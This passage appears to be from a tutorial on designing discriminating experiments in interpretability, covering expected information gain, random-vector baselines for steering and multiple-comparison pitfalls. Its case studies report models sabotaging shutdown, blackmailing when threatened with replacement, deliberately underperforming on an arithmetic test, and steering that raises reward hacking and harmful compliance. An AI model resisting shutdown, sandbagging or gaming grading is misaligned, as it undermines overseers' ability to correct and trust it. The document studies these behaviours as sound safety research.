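Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give an equivalent form, which for a list of hypotheses becomes

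$$\text{EIG} = \text{Ent}[P(E)] - \sum_i P(H_i)\,\text{Ent}[P(E\mid H_i)].$$

Here $\text{Ent}[P(E)]$ is large when the result is hard to predict, and the sum subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if she knew which hypothesis was true. An experiment scores well when the hypotheses make confident predictions that conflict. If the result is a coin toss under every hypothesis, it is as unpredictable as possible, but she would learn nothing from it about which hypothesis is true.

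### Measuring where the predictions differ

In the 1960s and 1970s, statisticians worked on a practical version of this problem, in which a scientist has two equations for the same process that both fit the data so far, and she can choose where to measure next. Hunter and Reiner proposed a simple rule in 1965 (described in *Robust discrimination designs*, Wiens, 2009). The scientist fits both equations to the existing data, then takes the next measurement at the input $x$ where the squared difference between their predictions is largest.

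Wiens compares two curves that rise steeply and then flatten out, $1-e^{-x}$ and $1.22x/(0.91+x)$. The constants in the second curve make it match the first as closely as possible for $x$ between 0.1 and 5. At $x=1$ the curves predict 0.63 and 0.64. The gap is widest at $x=0.3$, where they predict 0.26 and 0.30. If the noise is the same at every $x$, the average strength of the evidence grows with the square of the gap, so one measurement at $x=0.3$ provides as much evidence on average as dozens at $x=1$.

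Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, dealt with several competing models at once. They wanted the experiment with the largest expected drop in entropy, but the exact calculation involved a difficult integral, so they maximised an upper bound instead. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, explain the bound as a weighted sum over pairs of hypotheses:

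$$D = \sum_{i<j} P(H_i)\,P(H_j)\,\big[I(i,j)+I(j,i)\big],$$

where $I(i,j)$ is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio for $H_i$ over $H_j$ when $H_i$ is true. A pair counts for more when both of its members are still plausible. Meeter and colleagues noticed that an experiment can nevertheless score well by separating hypotheses that earlier data have almost ruled out, if it separates them very sharply. They also thought it strange to maximise an upper bound on the gain rather than a lower one.

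Their simulations show how much the choice of experiment can reduce the number needed. In one, a computer had to find the one coin in a set that landed heads 45% of the time rather than 50%. With 12 coins, tossing them at random took 24,206 tosses on average, while always tossing the coin that currently looked most likely to be the odd one took 6,060. With three coins the reduction was smaller, from 2,695 tosses to 1,518.

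In 1975, Atkinson and Fedorov introduced T-optimality, a criterion that treats one model as true and selects the measurements at which the rival's predictions would be furthest off, even after the rival had been refitted as favourably as possible. Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2012), in *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models*, call the paper that introduced it fundamental. The same idea applies to explanations in words, because they can be adjusted too. If the researcher's formal letters from upset people contain swearing, a defender of the informal-wording explanation can say that $v$ responds to swearing in particular. Letters that are long, polite and correctly punctuated make that explanation harder to adjust.

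### Three tests of the upset-user vector

The researcher considers three explanations of why adding $v$ makes replies gentler. The vector may represent the concept "the user is upset" (probability 0.4), adding any vector of that size may have the same effect (0.4), or the vector may represent informal wording (0.2). For now she ignores the possibility that $v$ directly promotes a few gentle words. The entropy of these probabilities is 1.52 bits.

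She could add $v$ on a new batch of ordinary messages and see whether replies get gentler again. She could compare $v$ with 19 random vectors of the same length and see whether $v$ has the largest effect. Or she could run a crossed test, removing $v$ on formal messages from upset people and slangy messages from calm people, to see whether only the replies to the upset people become less gentle.

| Test | Chance of success if $v$ is the concept | If any push works | If $v$ is informal wording | Expected gain |
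|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steering | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits |
| Comparison with random vectors | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.59 bits |
| Crossed test | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.51 bits |

Plain steering would give her no information because every explanation predicts the same result. In the comparison with random vectors, the chance of success is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.56. Success would change the three probabilities to 0.64, 0.04 and 0.32, with an entropy of 1.11 bits. Failure would change them to 0.09, 0.86 and 0.05, with an entropy of 0.70 bits. The expected entropy after the comparison is therefore 0.56 × 1.11 + 0.44 × 0.70 = 0.93 bits, which is 0.59 bits less than she started with. The same calculation gives an expected reduction of 0.51 bits for the crossed test.

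Suppose she runs the comparison and $v$ beats all the random vectors. Repeating the comparison with fresh messages and fresh random vectors would now have an expected gain of only 0.10 bits, even if its result were independent of the last one. The crossed test would still have an expected gain of 0.49 bits, so it is now a much better choice. Box and Hill's $D$ ranks the two tests in the same order before and after the comparison. If the crossed test also succeeds, the probability that $v$ represents the concept reaches 94%. If it fails, informal wording becomes the most probable hypothesis, at 75%.

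If $v$ had lost to the random vectors, repeating the comparison would have been expected to yield 0.34 bits and the crossed test only 0.19. The best second experiment depends on the result of the first, which is why Rainforth and colleagues say that choosing experiments one at a time usually works better than fixing the whole series in advance. If she is certain to run both tests, though, the expected total is 0.96 bits in either order.

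The ranking also depends on what she wants to know. She may only care whether $v$ represents the concept, not which of the other explanations is true if it doesn't. Rainforth and colleagues point out that expected information gain can be defined for almost any quantity of interest. For this yes-or-no question, the crossed test still has an expected gain of 0.51 bits, but the comparison with random vectors drops to 0.25, since a vector that represents informal wording would pass it as easily as one that represents the concept. In that case, she should start with the crossed test.

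The expected gain also depends on the number of random vectors. If any push works equally well, $v$ is one of 20 similar vectors and has the largest effect one time in 20, hence the 0.05. With only three random vectors, it would have the largest effect one time in four, and the comparison's expected gain would be 0.34 bits, less than the crossed test's.

### A table of predictions

Few researchers will calculate entropies before each experiment, but they can get most of the benefit from a table with a row for each experiment and a column for each explanation. Each cell holds a rough probability that the experiment comes out a certain way if that explanation is true. The researcher should fill in the table and write down what counts as success before she sees any results. "Replies get gentler" is too vague because it lets her decide afterwards how much gentler they had to be.

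Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, described in 2025 how he finds experiments to put in such a table. He imagines that a hypothesis is true, works out what else would have to be true, and looks for a consequence he can test. In his view, a great experiment distinguishes conclusively between several plausible hypotheses and is practical to run. He thinks explicit numbers are usually overkill, but he finds the Bayesian habit of comparing hypotheses useful. One of the most common reasons he gives for dismissing a paper is that he can see a simple, boring explanation of the results that the authors never tested.

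The researcher can drop any row in which all the cells agree. For each remaining row, she can estimate the expected gain in bits and divide it by the hours the experiment takes. Suppose the comparison with random vectors takes two hours and the crossed test takes eight, because she has to collect and check the messages. At the start, the comparison would yield about 0.30 bits an hour and the crossed test 0.06. Once $v$ has outperformed the random vectors, repeating the comparison would yield 0.05 bits an hour, slightly less than the crossed test, which is still at 0.06.

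Comparing experiments by expected information per hour can mislead when repeating the quicker one can add little information. If the crossed test took 12 hours instead of eight, repeating the comparison would seem a better use of her time, even though unlimited repeats would yield at most 0.22 bits, because they could only settle whether any push works.

Nanda also recommends judging experiments by information gained per unit of time. He suggests doing fast experiments first, even crude ones, and asking how to find out as quickly as possible if a project is doomed. A slow, conclusive experiment makes more sense near the end, when the researcher knows exactly what she needs to show. This advice especially suits work on model internals, where many experiments take only minutes and running one can be faster than debating its expected gain.

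Several hypotheses in the table may also be partly true, like the theories of the Great Lakes that Chamberlin discussed. In *Why did my model do that?* (2026), Aditya and Gerson describe a case in which several causes worked together. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors and gave it files showing that the company's main client used the company's product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate to 35%, and the rate came close to zero only when they removed several other reasons as well. Changing the country to Sweden had no effect in the original set-up but lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once the stronger reasons were gone, so testing one cause at a time would have ruled out the country too early.

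### When the true explanation is not on the list

Mayo's warning about hypotheses that don't cover all the possibilities also applies here. Wiens raises it against the classical designs, which assume that one of the listed models has the correct form. Rainforth and colleagues concede that the method can only be as good as its model of the experiment, and say that rules of thumb may be better when nobody can build an accurate one. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, explain that expected information gain is especially fragile because it uses the assumed predictions twice, to work out both how likely each result is and what the experimenter would conclude from it. If those predictions are wrong, an experiment can have a high expected information gain and still provide little information.

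For example, if the word-promoting explanation that the researcher left out is right, $v$ will still beat random vectors, and removing $v$ could still make replies to formal, upset people less gentle. We can give this explanation a prior probability of 10%, scale the other three down to make room, and let it predict success in both tests with probability 0.9. After both succeed, the probability that $v$ represents the concept is 75%, not 94%, and that of the missing explanation has risen to 21%. The experiments were well chosen for the original list, but they don't help rule out the added explanation.

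One partial remedy is to add a column for "something else". Its predictions are unknown, so giving each result a probability of 0.5 is a reasonable start. If "something else" has a prior probability of 10%, the expected gain from plain steering rises from zero to 0.06 bits, because a failure would now suggest that none of the listed explanations is right or that the code has a bug. That makes plain steering worth running once if it takes little time. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) proposes a criterion for the same purpose that scores an experiment by how well it can detect that the assumed statistical model is wrong.

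Another remedy is to trust the predictions less. Abdulsamad and colleagues assume that the world differs from the experimenter's model in the most unhelpful way possible, within a set limit. The best response turns out to be Bayes' rule with each likelihood raised to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$P_\alpha(H\mid E)\;\propto\;P(H)\,P(E\mid H)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1/2$, a likelihood ratio of 18 counts as only 4.2. At that setting, the robust version of the expected gain is 0.38 bits for the comparison with random vectors and 0.31 bits for the crossed test, so both look less valuable but their order stays the same. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that a related method did about as well as the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when it was wrong. These methods protect against predictions that are somewhat off,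 but they can't supply an explanation that nobody has thought of.

Nanda warns that hypothesis testing is usually pictured as starting from a complete list of hypotheses, whereas most of the probability should normally be on something the researcher hasn't yet considered. To find it, the researcher has to explore. He says that junior researchers often get stuck because they think they should already have a hypothesis when they are still finding out what there is to explain. At that stage he recommends running many quick experiments, plotting the data from different angles, and paying attention to anomalies. He also advises against stopping at the first plausible idea.

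Exploration should come first when the researcher can't fill in the table or would put most of the probability in the "something else" column. For the upset-user vector, she might spend an afternoon reading the messages with the highest and lowest dot products with $v$, and the replies produced at several steering strengths. She may well notice that the gentler replies keep repeating the same few words, and could then add the missing explanation to her list. She should go back to exploring whenever a result is improbable under every column.

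### A cheap test of why models resist shutdown

Sometimes the discriminating experiment is a change of a few sentences in a prompt. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a set of maths problems, which many people took as a sign of self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda suspected that the models were confused about which instruction came first. They tested this on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model of that year, in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*

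In their version of the set-up, the user tells the model to keep calling a command that returns maths problems and to submit all its answers at the end. The third call returns a warning that the next one will shut the machine down. A model that makes the next call loses its chance to submit the answers. The team counted any action other than making that call as non-compliance, even briefly exploring the file system. Each condition had 1,000 runs.

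Both explanations predict that the model will often fail to comply in the original set-up. Their predictions differ when the instructions are explicit, and also when shutdown no longer interferes with the task.

| Condition | Compliance expected from a strong survival drive | Compliance expected if ambiguity is the cause | Observed compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | Low | Low | 7% |
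| Model told beforehand to allow a shutdown | Low | Higher | 84% |
| Model told that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | Low | Near 100% | 100% |
| The same, and model told that it will be wiped and replaced | Lowest | Near 100% | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | Low | Near 100% | 100% |

Adding the threat of replacement is useful because it makes the hypotheses' predictions differ more. A strong survival drive should lower compliance most under this threat, while ambiguity gives no reason to expect a change. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tried the clarified prompts on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and neither model tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

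The ambiguity hypothesis came from reading the model's written reasoning. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it always wrote that it needed to complete its task or save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also expressed uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reports a small independent replication on o4-mini using Palisade's code. The model bypassed the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompts, and in none of 100 runs with clarified prompts. Palisade's earlier clarifications had reduced resistance without eliminating it. They also worked less well than the Google DeepMind team's prompts when that team tried both, so the exact wording matters a good deal.

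The clarified prompt changed more than one thing. The model had sometimes made no call, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown, so the team also told it in the new prompt to keep calling the command. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from that instruction. Aditya and Gerson say the main difficulty with experiments on prompts is knowing everything that a change of wording has changed.

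*How to design environments for understanding model motives* (Gerson and Aditya, 2026) describes a similar experiment with the same difficulty. Gerson and Aditya told DeepSeek R1 that it was being evaluated for deployment, and a file contained a rule that models scoring above 50% in arithmetic would not be deployed. R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, though it could get nearly everything right. Two separate changes meant to clarify the user's intentions reduced that figure to 6.5% and 4.2%, about as low as when R1 had a reason to do well. This fits their explanation that R1 had interpreted the user as wanting a low score. But one version labelled the passage about consequences as something for models to ignore, and the other stated that the passage had been removed so that models would not see it. A model with a mild preference for being deployed might have followed the label instead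 of acting on that preference.

The shutdown study also leaves open whether the model has a mild preference against being shut down. A model that has this preference but gives way to clear orders would comply in every condition where the order is clear, as would a model with no preference. The study's likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is therefore close to 1, and Google DeepMind say the set-up is too noisy to measure such a preference.

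In the comments under *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one reader proposed a rival hypothesis that makes the same predictions: the model reasons that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, as it would almost any task, but this reason is too weak to make it disobey an explicit order. Nanda agreed that the model may reason this way about the task at hand, but denied that the results are evidence of a general drive that would appear without such a task. Palisade's researchers have since said that they never claimed a survival drive and that they also attribute the behaviour largely to a drive to complete tasks. Much of the remaining dispute is therefore about how worrying a drive to complete tasks would be, which these experiments could not settle.

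Another commenter suggested training a goal into the model and leaving it out of the instructions. Resistance should then disappear if it depends only on conflicting instructions, but remain if any strong goal can produce it. A third mentioned a study by Anthropic in which most models threatened with replacement resorted to blackmail even without an assigned goal. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a wish to survive, from faulty reasoning about the company's interests, or from suspicion of the set-up. These three explanations could be compared in another table, but they all predict the blackmail, so observing it does not distinguish between them.

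## Why a direction must be compared with random directions

The comparison with random vectors was the researcher's best first experiment because it could rule out the least interesting explanation of the gentler replies, that adding any vector of that length would have the same effect. But the comparison is easy to run badly. She needs enough random vectors, they must be the right length, and any tuning or selection done for $v$ must also be done for them.

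### The argument and its premises

The case for the baseline has two premises.

1. A push on the activations has a size and a direction.
2. Size alone can change behaviour, so many pushes of the same size in unrelated directions might have changed it too.

The effect of adding $v$ therefore combines the effect of adding any vector of that size with the effect specific to $v$'s direction. It supports a claim about the direction only to the extent that it exceeds the effect of adding vectors of the same size in other directions.

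The first premise is geometric, but the second is empirical and can be false, since a very small push in an arbitrary direction may have no measurable effect. The only way to find out for a given model, layer and strength is to try some arbitrary directions, which means running the baseline.

A better objection to requiring a comparison with random directions is that some effects are too specific to need it. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) added a "Paris" vector while a model wrote a neutral story, and the story turned towards the Eiffel Tower while staying fluent. Hardly any arbitrary push would do that, so even without testing random directions, the result is unlikely if any push would work equally well. The comparison is still needed for effects such as gentler or more cautious replies, more refusals and lower accuracy, which a model might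 produce simply because something has disturbed it.

Wu and colleagues ran the baseline anyway. Their test passes only if the Paris vector raises the probability of Paris words relative to Tokyo words, the Tokyo vector does the reverse, and random directions don't produce the effect.

### How a push can work without carrying a concept

Each block of a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before reading it. (This is one of the rescaling steps that the formula for the stream left out.) Suppose the activation $h$ has length $\|h\|$, and the researcher adds a vector $u$ that is at right angles to it and $c$ times as long. By Pythagoras, the sum has length

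$$\|h+u\| = \|h\|\sqrt{1+c^2}.$$

Rescaling the sum back to the old length multiplies everything in it by $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$, including the original signal. The next block receives the signal at 99.5% of its original strength when $c=0.1$, 71% when $c=1$, and 45% when $c=2$. This calculation doesn't depend on what $u$ stands for. If a model refuses a request when some reading of the activation passes a threshold, adding a meaningless direction could take the reading below that threshold just by shrinking the original signal.

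The push also makes the later layers' contributions a smaller share of the stream. Those layers take a rescaled copy of the stream as input, so their outputs stay about the same size, but the push has made the stream they add to longer.

In the three-dimensional toy, $v$ has length 1.80 and the calm message's activation has length 2.03, so steering at strength 1 already gave $c=0.89$. Pushes of that relative size are risky in real models. In *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) warn that too large a push may destroy the information in the activation and make the generated text collapse. Wu and colleagues found that the effect of their concept vectors peaked at low to intermediate strengths, then fell as the model's output degraded. Beyond the peak, comparing $v$ with random vectors is mostly a comparison between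 damaged models.

### Matching the length

A random vector is norm-matched if it has the same length as the vector under test. To make one, draw a list $g$ of $d$ independent numbers from a normal distribution, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and rescale it:

$$r = \|v\|\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

The normal distribution makes every direction equally likely. The rescaling gives $r$ the same length as $v$, so the two pushes are equally large at any given strength.

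Leaving out the rescaling can make the baseline worthless. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B, an open Google model. These vectors have 5,376 dimensions and an average length of 4,664. A random vector of 5,376 standard normal numbers has a length of about 73. Anyone who used it without rescaling would be comparing a concept vector with a random vector 64 times shorter, and would almost certainly find that the concept vector had a larger effect.

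The lengths of those 500 vectors also vary, with a standard deviation of 982, so a random vector matched in length to one concept's vector is too long or too short for another's. Length also matters when researchers compare methods of extracting vectors. *Steering Awareness* (2025) normally left each vector at its natural length but rescaled all of them to a common length when comparing extraction methods. Otherwise, a method could have looked better merely because it produced longer vectors.

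Vector length can also distort comparisons between models. Wu and colleagues built concept vectors in five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and found that the ratio of vector length to activation length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27, with no clear relation to model size. The same nominal strength therefore changed the activations by a different relative amount in each model. With unscaled vectors, a fixed layer and a simple measure of success, steering seemed to work better in larger models, which could easily be mistaken for an ability that emerges with scale.

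They then set the push to a fixed fraction of the activation's length,

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts. The trend was no longer statistically significant, although the data still allowed a moderate one. Units were only part of the problem, because correcting the layer or the measure of success also removed the trend.

Even within one model, a fixed vector at a fixed strength does not affect every token equally. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) points out that the result depends on the original length of each token's activation and how far it already pointed along the vector. The paper compares six ways of steering, some of which restore the activation's original length after adding the vector. If the researcher uses one of those for $v$, she must also use it for the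 random vectors, and add them at the same token positions in the same messages.

### Random directions in thousands of dimensions

A random vector can stand in for a push with no particular meaning only if it is unlikely to point substantially along the concept's direction $v$ by accident. In high dimensions, it almost never does. The cosine between two vectors is their dot product after both are scaled to length 1, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If $v$ is used as one axis, its cosine with a random unit vector is that vector's coordinate along the axis. The vector's $d$ squared coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average by symmetry, so the squared cosine averages $1/d$. The cosine itself averages zero, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$.

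In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and $v$ has a standard deviation of 0.016. Zhu and colleagues give model widths from 1,536 in a small Qwen model to 16,384 in the largest Llama 3.1, for which the standard deviations are 0.026 and 0.008. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector has less than one chance in a billion of reaching a cosine of 0.1 with $v$, and there is a 97% chance that 20 random vectors all have cosines within 0.05 of zero. The toy example is misleading here because it has only three dimensions, where the standard deviation is 0.58 and a random vector often has a large component along $v$.

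A random vector contains a very small amount of every concept. Suppose an activation is the sum of 100 equally strong signals at right angles to one another, so that each has a tenth of the activation's length. Adding a random vector as long as the activation adds noise of about 0.016 of that length to the reading of each signal, or roughly a sixth of the signal, on top of the dilution. The model's later layers take thousands of such readings, and some of them are bound to be close to a threshold.

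The same geometry shows how high a bar the baseline sets. For a small push, the change in any smooth measure of behaviour is approximately the dot product of the push with a vector $g$, which points in the direction that raises the measure fastest. The effect of $v$ is then proportional to its cosine with $g$, while the effects of random vectors of the same length are scattered around zero. Dividing the first by the standard deviation of the second gives

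$$\frac{\text{effect of } v}{\text{spread of random effects}} \approx \sqrt{d}\,\cos(v,g).$$

With 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of just 0.05 between $v$ and the direction that matters is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for random vectors, enough to beat 20 of them nearly every time. Yet only 0.25% of $v$'s squared length would lie along that direction. Beating random vectors therefore gives only modest support to a claim about $v$, although failing to beat them counts heavily against it.

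Vectors made from real text overlap much more than random ones do. The pairwise cosines of the 500 concept vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* average 0.032, with a standard deviation of 0.281. That standard deviation is about 20 times the 0.014 expected for random directions in 5,376 dimensions, and random vectors would match it only in a space of about 13 dimensions. Vectors built by the same method from unrelated contrasts are therefore often a stricter comparison than random ones.

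### Running the comparison

Before drawing any random vectors, the researcher should fix the layer, the strength, the messages and the way she scores gentleness. She then takes these steps.

1. Draw $B$ random vectors and scale each to the length of $v$. If she removed some directions from $v$ to clean it, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with their emotion vectors, she removes them from the random vectors too, before scaling.
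2. Run the identical pipeline with each vector, using the same messages, sampling settings and scoring.
3. Plot the change in gentleness for every random vector, and mark where $v$ falls.
4. Count the random vectors whose change is at least as extreme as that of $v$, and compute

$$p = \frac{1+\text{number of random vectors at least as extreme}}{B+1}.$$

This is a Monte Carlo p-value, the chance that $v$ would rank at least this high if it were no different from the random vectors. In that case, $v$ would rank first with probability $1/(B+1)$. The 1 in the numerator counts $v$ itself, so the p-value is never zero. With 20 random vectors, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and reaching 0.01 takes 99.

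She needs to define "at least as extreme" in advance. If she predicted gentler replies, she can count only the random vectors that make replies gentler by at least as much as her vector does. If she would have counted a change in either direction as a result, she has to include random vectors that cause equally large or larger changes in both directions.

Suppose $v$ raises gentleness by 1.8 points on a ten-point scale, and 20 random vectors produce changes from −0.5 to 1.1, with an average of 0.3. Then $p$ is 0.048. The average also shows that a typical push of this size produces a sixth of the effect, which the p-value doesn't show. As with Chamberlin's Great Lakes, the rival explanation, that any push of this size raises gentleness, is partly true. If all 20 changes had been within 0.1 of zero, $p$ would have been the same, although $v$ would have stood out far more clearly. If a single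 random vector had scored 1.9, $p$ would have doubled to 0.095. A plot of the whole distribution shows these details, which the phrase "random vectors had less effect" omits.

$B$ is the number of random vectors, however many messages she tests. Testing one random vector on ten thousand messages would measure that vector's effect very precisely, but not how much the effect varies between random vectors. With only one random vector, $p$ cannot go below 0.5.

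In their study of answer letters, Gao and colleagues drew five norm-matched random vectors and subtracted their average effect from that of the vector under test. This removes the effect that random vectors of that size have in common. It does not measure how much the effects of individual random vectors vary, and opposite effects cancel in the average. The study's narrow error margins reflect variation between test questions, not between random vectors. With five draws, the Monte Carlo p-value for any one vector could be no lower than 0.17. These limitations matter less for the main finding, because the comparison between letters and meanings used the same vector on both sides.

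*Angular Steering* (2025) describes a method that rotates the activation within a plane defined by two directions instead of adding a vector, so the baseline has to be a random plane rather than a random direction. In experiments on steering refusal, replacing one of the two directions with a random one made control noticeably worse in most models. Control stayed robust in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which suggests that the remaining refusal direction was mostly responsible for it there. On random planes, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct differed somewhat from the other models because its behaviour changed in erratic spikes as the angle turned, so a test of one random plane at a single angle could have hit a spike or missed the spikes entirely.

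### When the researcher tuned the layer and strength

Most people try a vector at more than one layer, which raises the same problem as picking the best of 20, where a useless vector had a 64% chance of succeeding somewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a famous example of this error from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many places without correcting for their number.

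If a researcher picks the best layer for $v$ and then draws random vectors only at that layer, her p-value tends to be too small. Suppose she tests $v$ at 20 layers and compares its largest effect with the effects of 20 random vectors at that layer. If $v$ is useless and effects have the same distribution at every layer, the largest of all 40 effects is as likely to come from $v$ as from the random vectors. So $v$ has a 50% chance of beating every random vector, in which case she would report $p=0.048$.

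To fix this, she runs the same search for each random vector. She tries it at all 20 layers and all the strengths she tried for $v$, keeps its best result, and compares the best result for $v$ with the best results for the random vectors. This makes the p-value valid again. Unlike a standard correction for 20 tests, this method also accounts for the similarity that neighbouring layers tend to show in their results, since the random vectors go through the same layers. But with 20 layers, five strengths and 20 random vectors, she needs 2,000 more runs.

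She can save most of them by choosing the layer and strength without using $v$. Wu and colleagues did this with 24 concepts, from cities to abstractions. They chose the settings on some of the concepts and scored the vectors for the rest. When they instead set the layer by hand at two-thirds of the way up and made the push as long as the activation, between 25% and 88% of concepts passed their test, depending on which of the five Qwen3 models they used. With settings chosen on other concepts, between 71% and 100% passed, and every model's best layer was about 80% of the way up.

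Holding out messages instead of concepts would not have solved the problem. A random direction can have a real effect at one layer, and that effect will reappear on new messages. If the researcher chose the layer because $v$ did well there, testing on new messages will confirm that $v$ has an effect at that layer, but it can't correct for the 19 other layers at which $v$ might have had an effect. She could instead use the French-language vector from her set-up check to choose the layer, and then test $v$ there once.

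Choosing among neurons causes the same problem. Wu and colleagues looked for the single neurons that responded most selectively to each concept. In a representative model, the gap between a neuron's average response to its concept and its response to other text was about six standard deviations on the data used to find the neurons, but about two on new data. For several concepts, the gap on new data was smaller than the gap for made-up concepts.

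### Random steering can change safety-relevant behaviour

Several recent experiments support the premise that the size of a steering vector alone can change a model's behaviour. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in random directions raised the rate at which models complied with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Harmless-looking features from sparse autoencoders had comparable effects. A researcher who tested only those features might have looked for a harmful meaning in their labels, but the random baseline suggests that the labels had little to do with it. For the same reason, raising harmful compliance to 10% is not enough to show that a vector is connected with harm.

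In the 2026 post *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, researchers built a vector for the open model Qwen3.6-27B from pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said a script would check the answer, and the other said a person would rate it. Steering towards the script-checked prompts made the model behave worse on several safety tests. A commenter repeated some of the tests with one norm-matched random vector. The table gives the results at strengths of −0.3 and +0.3.

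| Measure | Grader vector, −0.3 / +0.3 | Random vector, −0.3 / +0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of leaking information | 0.34 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.48 |
| Rate of choosing a lethal action | 0.14 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Reward-hacking gap (exploiting flaws in grading) | 5 / 32 | 17 / 14 |
| Score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | 0.881 / 0.796 | 0.853 / 0.857 |

The random vector changed the leaking rate by 0.46, nearly as much as the grader vector's 0.58. The rates are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 runs per condition. If so, a change of 0.46 is about six standard errors, too large to be explained by chance variation between runs. The random vector had almost no effect on reward hacking or truthfulness. The evidence that the grader direction in particular matters is therefore much stronger for some measures than for others, and one random vector is too few to quantify it for any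 of them.

The random vector raised the leaking rate at one sign and lowered it at the other, so its effect does not look like generic damage either. At a third of the strength, the rates were 0.78 and 0.62, a difference of 0.16, so the difference was roughly proportional to the strength. The dot product with $g$ predicts this for any vector that happens to have a component along $g$.

Opposite effects from $v$ and $-v$ count against generic damage, but they are no evidence that the direction has anything to do with its label, because a random direction can also raise a rate when added and lower it when subtracted. The opposite effects of Sofroniew and colleagues' "blissful" and "hostile" vectors on activity ratings are somewhat better evidence, since one could predict from the labels which vector would raise the ratings and which would lower them. A pair of random vectors would still match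 that prediction one time in four if each was equally likely to raise or lower the ratings.

### Reading along a random direction

The argument also applies to experiments that only read activations. Suppose the passages whose activations have the highest dot products with $v$ share a theme. This supports a claim about $v$ only if the top passages for random directions are less likely to share one.

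Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT's final layer gives each sentence 768 numbers, which they called neurons. The ten sentences with the highest values of neuron 221 suggested a convincing theme in each collection of text, but the theme changed between collections. In questions from the website Quora, several of the top sentences asked about the meaning of a song. In passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking documents and business cards out of bags and pockets.

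The team then showed two annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction, and some ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators did not know whether a set contained top sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
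|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns were about equally strong for neurons and random directions, covering an average of 6.8 and 6.9 of the ten sentences, respectively. In the random sets where annotators found a pattern, it covered an average of 5.1. With so few sets, the 95% margin on the difference between 80% and 82% is about 20 percentage points, so neurons could still be somewhat more or less interpretable than random directions. Someone who had looked only at neurons would have believed they were dramatically more interpretable, which these results rule out.

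Which baseline to use depends on the claim. With random sentences as the baseline, a pattern in a neuron's top sentences has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.14, or nearly 6, in favour of the hypothesis that those sentences have something in common. But the pattern gives almost no evidence about whether the neuron is special, because random directions show a pattern 82% of the time. Even if every special neuron showed one, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1/0.82, or about 1.2.

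Bolukbasi and colleagues explain why arbitrary directions look meaningful. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be alike. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the far end of a direction holds a different cluster in each collection. Across the four collections they used, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The random sets show that annotators also make mistakes.

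The problem seen in BERT, a small and old model, persists with newer methods. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that sparse autoencoders whose directions stay close to their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on some common measures of interpretability.

A random direction is much less likely to fit a label chosen beforehand than one someone thinks up after reading the passages. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for any pattern, which almost every direction has, while the researcher is looking for a particular one. She could take the top ten messages for $v$ and for each of 20 random directions, shuffle the 21 sets, and ask a colleague who doesn't know which is which to pick the set whose writers seem most upset. If the colleague picks the set for $v$, the p-value is again 1/21. She should draw the messages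 from several sources, because in a collection made up mostly of complaints, the top messages for many random directions would also seem upset.

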